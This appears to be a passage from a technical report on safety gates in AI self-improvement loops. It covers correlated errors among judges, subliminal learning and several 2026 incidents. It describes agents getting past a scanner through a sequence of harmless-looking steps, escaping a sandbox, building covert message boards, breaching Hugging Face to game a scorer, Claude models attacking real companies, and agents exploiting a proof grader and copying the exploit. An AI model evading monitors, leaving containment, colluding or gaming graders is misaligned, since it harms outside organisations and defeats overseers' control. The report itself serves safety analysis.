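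Attempts to repair the damage afterwards only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Preventing the loss of a safeguard is therefore better than trying to restore it later.

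### Freezing the safeguards

The simplest way to preserve a loop's safeguards is to keep the loop from editing them. In four loops where a language model wrote the edits, So and colleagues restored the safety text before each test. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate they tried with model-written edits, and misused logins in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B.

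Freezing also worked where safeguards reduced task performance. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the confirmation rule kept all six harnesses protected, while the loop could still delete the other rules. The final harnesses solved 94.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the greedy gate.

However, the developer has to know which text to freeze. In OpsSim, the researchers knew from earlier measurements that the confirmation rule was enough on its own. Other text can also weaken a frozen rule. In one of the four AppWorld loops, the model added a tip elsewhere in the harness telling the assistant not to waste a step on extra account checks, which discouraged the assistant from following the frozen rule.

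### Testing with each safeguard removed

Another remedy is to measure the margin directly. When an edit changes the safety text, the gate makes several copies of the new version, each missing a different rule, and runs each one on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the edit only if all the copies are protected. If the results are accurate, losing any single rule cannot make the harness unsafe, so its margin is at least 2.

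The table compares this gate with others in the AppWorld loops that had planted deletions. The large harm test ran each new version 120 times on trap tasks and used about as much computing as the removal test.

| Gate | Unprotected loops | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with harm test on the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
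| Greedy, with large harm test | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with each rule removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large harm test prevented every loop from becoming unprotected, but five of its six harnesses ended with a margin of only 1. The removal test did somewhat better on margin and much better under the weaker model. The significance test did best on both, but only because the rules in AppWorld had little downside, so deleting them brought no clear gain.

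The removal test fell short of its intended margin of 2 in four of the six loops, because 30 runs give only a rough estimate. A copy passes if at most one run ends in harm, so a copy with a true harm rate of 10% has an 18% chance of passing. The gate also checks only whether each rule is needed, not how it is worded. In all three loops where a language model wrote the edits, the model weakened the match check.

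The main drawback appears when safeguards slow the work down. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the removal test protected every harness by keeping three of the four rules, but the agent then solved only 64.6% of ordinary tasks instead of 100%. A developer would have to decide whether the extra safeguards are worth the lost performance.

More rules also require more test runs. A harness with ten rules needs ten copies, each missing one rule, and 300 runs for each edit the gate checks. Testing the loss of every pair of rules would take another 45 copies and 1,350 runs. Testing only edits to the safety text would avoid many of these runs, but it would have missed GEPA's change to the note template.

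## Do several gates in a row fail independently?

A harness that stays safe after losing any one of its rules can still become unsafe if a single cause disables two rules at once. Similarly, a single cause can make several gates miss the same unsafe change. Suppose a change takes effect only if four gates accept it, and each gate misses 10% of unsafe changes. If their errors are independent, all four gates will miss 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of unsafe changes.

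Now suppose that 2% of unsafe changes lie in a blind spot common to all four gates, such as a kind of harm that nobody wrote a test for. Each gate still misses 10% overall, so it looks no worse when a developer tests it alone. But together the four gates miss about 2%, roughly 200 times the 0.01% they would miss if they failed independently.

| Number of gates | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, 2% common blind spot |
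|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Extra gates also reject good changes. Four gates that each accept 80% of safe and useful changes would together accept only 41% of them if the gates' wrongful rejections were independent. The fourth gate in the table therefore rejects a fair number of improvements while removing almost no risk.

The combined miss rate also depends on how the checks are connected. At Anthropic, an automated review flagged suspicious training environments and a person could then clear them, so a flawed environment could get through if either check made a mistake. If each check misses 10% of the flawed environments it checks, the review lets 10% through and the person wrongly clears another 9%, for a total of 19%.

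### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to allow for a flood or a maintenance error that disables every backup pump at once. They describe such common-cause failures with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause all the components share. In the example with four gates, the beta factor is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this method to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Let γ be the chance that a common cause makes every check miss a fault, and *q* the chance that any one check misses it otherwise. The chance that *k* checks all miss the fault is

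γ + (1 − γ) × *q*^*k*

Adding checks shrinks the second term, but γ stays the same. For an auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 90%, an illustrative figure that nobody measured. At that value, a second such gate would lower a 10% miss rate only to about 9%.

Even a mediocre gate helps far more if it doesn't share the other gates' blind spot. A fifth gate that caught only half of all unsafe changes, independently of the other four, would cut the joint miss rate from 2% to 1%, while a hundred more gates with the blind spot would leave it at 2%.

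The common cause matters most when the individual barriers are reliable. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a relatively small common cause can dominate the failure rate of two reliable barriers. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands, two independent ones fail together once in a million demands. A common cause that disables both once in 100,000 demands makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

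Checks can also fail together even when they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a classic experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to later theory, some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Replacing every shared component would therefore not reduce γ to zero.

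### Slices of cheese with holes

James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Critics in accident research object that the comparison does not explain what the holes are or why they line up. Leveson objects that such models show an accident as a straight path through separate barriers, even though the barriers may affect one another. In Anthropic's review of training environments, for example, human reviewers overruled some of the automated review's correct warnings.

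Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far AI safety techniques tend to fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. These conditions include a sudden jump in ability and a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, which could lead it to loosen all its gates at once. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment and covers ways of building safe models, so it gives no beta factor for a set of gates.

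### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors in language models that answer questions or judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

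Many developers hope to get around individual errors by letting several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *n* judges carry as much information as

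*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed on an answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Some items are harder or more ambiguous than others, so errors cluster on those items. Kohli accounted for this and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

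Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two gates used such judges and each missed 8% of unsafe changes. Both gates would miss 0.64% of unsafe changes if their errors were independent, but about 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56, which is a beta factor of nearly 60%.

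A vote can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Gates in a row can use a lone correct objection, because one rejection stops a change. But any mistaken objection also stops a change, so few good changes would survive 15 judges.

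Judges also favor models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges, which marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In an improvement loop, such a judge would tend to accept candidates that share its errors, and an accepted candidate may later become a judge.

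All these experiments used benchmark questions, and none tested a developer's own safety gates. The measured correlations are good reason to reject the assumption that gates fail independently, but they are not estimates of the beta factor at any company.

### Traits that pass through training data

Models may also share a flaw because one of them wrote training data for the others. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers alone, and the copy often came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. A gate on the training data would have had only numbers to check.

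Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to training adapter weights instead of the full model. They found that the trait was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The trait also depended on the surrounding text. One model trained with an opening instruction that named ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in less than 1% under one that named Qwen.

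Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about adapters. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, the trait weakened steadily as the adapter got larger. After training on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving model, a model with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full training. Adding data also strengthened the effect, as did penalties that keep the weights small. Full training needed orders of magnitude more data to pick up the trait, so it offers some protection but no guarantee. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in models that process images.

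Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a model with a hidden preference answered ordinary requests. A filter and a judge removed answers that hinted at the preference, but it still reached the next model, even though the judge had been told what to look for. Later work found subtle traces in the data that people and other judges could often spot, so this gate failed partly because its judge was not good enough.

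These experiments show how a proposer and its judge could acquire the same bias even if the training data for each passed review. The traits tested were harmless preferences, so the results do not show that a dangerous goal would spread as easily. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model, which is a reason to build the judge on a different one.

### What optimization does to a gate

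Engineers can treat the beta factor as roughly constant because a flood does not search for the weakest pump. An improvement loop keeps whatever passes, so the proposer ends up searching for weaknesses in the gates even if it has no harmful goal. Suppose an unsafe shortcut raises the score and the proposer submits 100 variants of it, each with the miss rates from the four-gate example. The chance that at least one variant passes is about 1% with independent errors and about 87% with the 2% blind spot.

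The proposer can also learn from the variant that passed and submit more like it. The share of unsafe proposals in the blind spot then climbs above 2%, so the false acceptance rate the developer measured at the start is out of date. Optimization can thus make a small gap in a gate the usual way through it. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on their own scores learn to exploit their own judges. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) list a similar danger for robots, where an error in scoring can reinforce a faulty movement that the robot then carries out on real hardware.

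A loop that controls what a test contains can pass it without exploiting any error in the grader. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful skills and notes for later tasks. On a real robot, the agent practiced each task for up to 12 hours, and on most tasks it stopped early after ten successes in a row. It also had to reset the scene between attempts, so it chose its own starting positions.

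Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row. A person then set up ten new scenes for each finished program. Only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in just four. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place. One agent's practice successes on this task were real, but it had rarely given itself hard cases. The block began more than 90 degrees from its target in only 10 of its 64 practice attempts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

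### A saved verifier that was wrong 91% of the time

In another SEAR experiment, the agents practiced in simulation without an outside judge and had to build their own success detectors. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a verifier to decide whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts, only three of which were failures. In all three the object had not moved, so the verifier had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

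The verifier reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent stopped trying whenever the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. This run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two runs with the same setup but without the faulty verifier.

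Three failures were far too few to calibrate a gate. Even if they had been a random sample and the verifier had caught all three, its false acceptance rate could have been as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. This was a single run in a simulator, so we can't infer from it how often agents build bad verifiers, but it shows that a common cause can act across rounds as well as across gates. Fifty sessions that all rely on one saved verdict provide no more evidence than the session that produced it.

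An evaluator can also become outdated even if nobody changes it. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It underrated stronger models because it failed to recognize right answers to questions it got wrong. Once a loop's candidates become more capable than the judge, selecting by its scores favors candidates that agree with its errors. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted answers a developer needs by at most half.

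### Separating the proposer from the judge

The obvious remedy is to let the loop propose changes but not judge them. In most of the simulated SEAR experiments, a sealed judge graded the agent's work. The agent could practice freely on one set of starting positions. The judge held two other sets, one for reporting scores during development and one for a single final test. The judge received the agent's frozen program and ignored any claim of success that came with it. Some agents still got around this separation, for example by reading the shapes of objects from files they could reach. The separation therefore has to cover anything that reveals the test, as well as the logs that feed it.

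A loop can still write tests for its own use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a coding system that writes its own tests to guide its search for a fix. A separate grader, which the search never uses, measures the result. The system accepts a self-written test only if the unrepaired program fails it, which excludes tests that any program would pass.

A loop can also improve its own evaluator if the evaluator is checked against something outside the loop. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks and improves its own harness. The researchers first divided the tasks into three sets, for fitting, validation and final testing. A mechanical check rejected any edit that named a particular task or benchmark, and the loop kept an edit only if it made the verifiers agree better with official labels on the validation tasks. It kept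 four edits in 32 rounds. This works because the tasks have official labels, which seldom exist for questions such as whether a model is honest.

A second agent that runs on the proposer's model may have the same blind spots, even though it has a different job. Likewise, an instruction that deceives an agent may also deceive a monitor from the same model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on three points: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts, which is sensible because a fully independent team can still reach the wrong conclusion from falsified logs. They modeled an internal audit with a real audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, and it reported 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure depends on their assumed values, including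 the 90% beta factor.

### Checks of different kinds

If gates fail together because they are alike, a developer should combine gates that work differently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. If a leading judge misses 8% of unsafe changes, adding a second with the same miss rate and an error correlation of 0.56 would leave a joint miss rate of about 4.8%. Adding a small judge that errs 34% of the time, about the average in the experiment, would instead leave about 3.6%. The small judge would reduce risk more, but it would also reject about a third of the good changes, so a developer might reserve it for changes that could do serious harm.

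Language models of any size learn from much the same text, so a check that does not rely on a model's opinion should add more than another model judge would. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the riskiest claims a panel accepts against outside evidence, because judges tend to miss the same false claims. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also argues for a signal from a different source. It warns that an average measure of independence can hide that signal's value, which may lie in the few cases where one vote decides the outcome.

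A coding agent's loop could combine a proved permission rule, a test on fresh jobs and a person who reads the edit. A persuasive explanation might mislead the person without affecting the rule, and the test might catch an action that the rule wrongly permits. Still, all three could fail if the specification left out a harm, or if the agent took control of the computer that runs the checks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars, where sensors that work on different principles often reduce the influence of common factors but can't eliminate it.

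Developers can measure part of this dependence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defines a ratio for a builder model that writes software and a verifier model that checks it. The ratio is the observed rate of undetected mistakes divided by the rate expected if the two models failed independently. Suppose the builder makes a mistake in 10% of test situations and the verifier misses 20% of mistakes that someone else planted. If their failures were independent, 2% of situations would end with an undetected mistake. If the observed figure is 6%, the ratio is 3, and the verifier is worse at catching this builder's mistakes than the planted ones. The ratio can also be below 1 if the two models are different enough that one is strong where the other is weak.

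The same approach works for two gates in a row. A developer can submit planted unsafe changes to both and count how many pass both. If 2% of the planted changes fall in a shared blind spot, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those changes. Under the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 30,000 planted changes, each caught by at least one gate, to show that the gates together miss less than 0.01%, as four independent gates would. A developer can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of, so a good result does not rule out a blind spot the developer shares with its gates.

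## What did the incidents of 2026 show about checks at each stage?

Real failures can reveal weaknesses in checks that tests with planted changes miss, and several such failures became known in 2026. They occurred in training runs, evaluations and internal use rather than in closed improvement loops, and most of the accounts come from the companies whose checks failed.

Some failures were misconfigurations that correcting one setting would have prevented. In others, each step or component passed its own check, but together they caused harm. A developer can correct a wrong setting once, but fixing one harmful combination may leave other steps or components that can combine to do the same harm.

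| Case | Stage | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use | Checks on single actions missed a harmful sequence | Monitoring of limited use |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation, after flawed training | Several barriers depended on one server, which also had security flaws | The victim's disclosure, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Evaluation | A misconfiguration left internet access open | A review of old records |
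| Google DeepMind's simulated conference | Research experiment | A shared library spread the errors of a faulty grader | The researchers' study of the run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | The model failed, and the gate held | Internal tests |

### Steps that each looked acceptable

OpenAI designed one of its internal models to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company allowed limited internal use under monitoring. The model then misbehaved in ways the existing evaluations had not captured.

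Many safeguards for such agents check one action at a time, blocking actions that the rules forbid and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI reports that on one job the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then took a series of steps that could each look acceptable, and it wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that their purpose was to get around the scanner.

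This resembles the compositional failures described earlier, except that the harm came from actions taken one after another instead of changes active at the same time. A monitor that read the whole record could easily have caught this because the model's output described what it was doing, but it would be harder to catch a model that left no such description.

The same model also broke out of its sandbox. It was working on a public contest for training small language models, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, and published its method. Earlier models had given up at this point, which is partly why none had escaped the sandbox before.

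OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Rollback could not undo the spread of the method once other people and models had built on it.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions on long jobs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether the model may continue.

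OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of jobs on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did nothing, so the low rating is partly due to luck. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and replaying old failures can't show how well the monitor handles new ones.

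OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the following weeks. It reported this on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its monitoring had gaps at the time, including research runs like the one behind the attack.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. Safety therefore depended mainly on containment. Each agent ran in its own container, without direct internet access, and got software from an internal package server.

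The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes a series of warnings:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
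- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the faults they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI let its hacking tests resume. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Another warning came in June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-search task and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

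Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, the security tool flagged the right activity while there was still time to act. People then judged that the activity could continue, and better detection would not have changed that judgment.

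The decision to restart on 7 July was also a gate, and it relied on the wrong evidence. OpenAI had repaired the faults that agents had already exploited but had not shown that agents would stop looking for others. The leaders of the incident response also did not yet understand what the message board meant.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about different agents inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation. Responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

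### A group that no single test contained

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 joined the attack. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI.

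Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Together, the agents reached results that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the outcome would help the others. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. A test of one agent in one container could not have revealed any of this, because there would have been no other agents to cooperate with.

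A group of agents becomes more dangerous simply by being larger. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would find a way out of its container. A test of 300 agents would show no escapes 97% of the time. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. In a run of 20,000, there would be an 86% chance that at least one got out, and if it could share the method, the others would not have to find it themselves.

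The package server was also a common cause of failure, because the barrier between agents and the barrier between the agents and the internet both depended on it. Agents had built their first message board by using the server's ordinary functions in a way nobody intended, without exploiting any flaw. This was purely a failure of combination, much like the telephone features that conflicted although each worked as designed. The escape to the internet also required security flaws in the server.

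In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. He cites a hacking group that got around safeguards by dividing a cyberattack among several sub-agents, and a case in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

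### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI traced some of the behavior back to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. OpenAI reviewed past reasoning records and found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about level, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

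Some of the agents that set up the new message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI believes this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. If so, a flaw that got past the checks at one stage produced a model better at defeating the checks at the next. No other incident comes as close to the danger in an improvement loop, though people started each run and no agent chose the changes to the model.

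The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the attack. OpenAI's charts show habits growing during training, but not what would have happened without the flawed tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training because it was outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI says that, in preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and harness used in customers' versions reduced their tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not using either safeguard at the time. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested the safeguards on an incident it already understood. The alert would also have gone to people, as one did on 27 June.

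The new rule addresses that weakness by requiring staff to pause a run unless they can show the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it.

### What outsiders could and could not confirm

Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read unredacted transcripts, so their account of the agents' behavior is the best independent evidence about any of these cases. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact private information, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine the company's safeguards, response or planned repairs, so the only support for the claim about earlier detection is OpenAI's own statement.

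The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Sol itself ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found errors in the model's analysis and warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Like a gate, an investigation can therefore have the same blind spots as the system it examines.

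The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents falsified the records that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records from those the investigators received. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. A monitor that reads the whole sequence would have a chance of noticing them, but one that checks each entry alone might accept them.

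Before the investigators published their findings, METR called for investigations that also cover causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs produced the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and an improvement loop would have moved on to later versions by then unless the developer paused it.

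### Internet access left open in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest was in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

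Isolation was supposed to be the main check. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, had left the access open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. Few other checks were in place, because Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, again to measure full ability.

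Three models responded differently when they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.
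- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model behaved best, but it acknowledges that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. Six runs in 141,006 is also a poor estimate of how often a model would do this with an open connection, because the total includes runs where the model never came near a real system.

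This was mostly a misconfiguration. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, and Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. But the false instruction made the open connection more dangerous, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. With a correct instruction, the models might have stopped sooner even though the connection was open.

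The case also shows that a record of a problem can look harmless for a long time. Once Anthropic looked for this problem, it found transcripts of concern and stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, then identified all three incidents on the second. It says that checking every internet path beforehand, watching the tests live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also said it would expand its monitoring of tests and check its outside partners more rigorously.

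### False proofs in a shared library

In Google DeepMind's *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. This was a research experiment, and nobody outside it came to harm. Unlike in the other cases, work that passed the gate went straight into the material the agents learned from.

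An automatic grader checked each proof, and the instructions forbade cheating. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to a shared library for everyone to study and closed the problem to all other agents.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes of the run. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Others came across its false proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted answers to all 34 remaining problems. The grader had seemed reliable for 37 acceptances in a row, but it became nearly worthless as a gate once agents began copying the exploit.

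The grader's flaw was ordinary, but cheating spread through a combination of sensible features. The library let agents learn from good work, and closing solved problems prevented duplication. With a faulty grader, agents learned to cheat from the library, and problems were closed before honest agents could finish them. Some agents that had at first refused to cheat changed their minds when they saw others succeed without penalty. Of all the agents, 9% cheated readily, 5% cheated after hesitating, and 62% never noticed.

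The other 24% objected by warning their peers, refusing to continue or sending bug reports to the organizers, some with proposed repairs. Nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or dispute a result. An improvement loop could have the same weakness if it collected warnings but no gate had to act on them.

At OpenAI, by contrast, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting the company and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The Google DeepMind agents had an official complaint channel and a library that made the cheating visible to all, but they also ran on a different model and had a different task, so the comparison can't show that a complaint channel makes agents report misconduct. The Next Web notes that the cheating recurred in independent runs, which makes it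 less likely that the result was a fluke.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that developers give agents official communication channels and monitor them. The incidents at OpenAI offer some support for this, since agents without such a channel built their own. But OpenAI suspects that its models learned the habit partly from training with an official collaboration tool, so agents that have an official channel may still seek others.

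### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September, a gate worked as intended. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The tests measured something relevant, since exceeding authorized limits was also the central problem in the summer's incidents, and OpenAI acted on the result at some commercial cost.

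One correct rejection is not enough to estimate the gate's false acceptance rate. A release gate also acts late, when a model may already have been running internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and the long-running model was in internal use when it escaped its sandbox. Even a perfect gate on public releases would not have stopped either model from running.

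## What more must be shown before the whole loop can be called safe?

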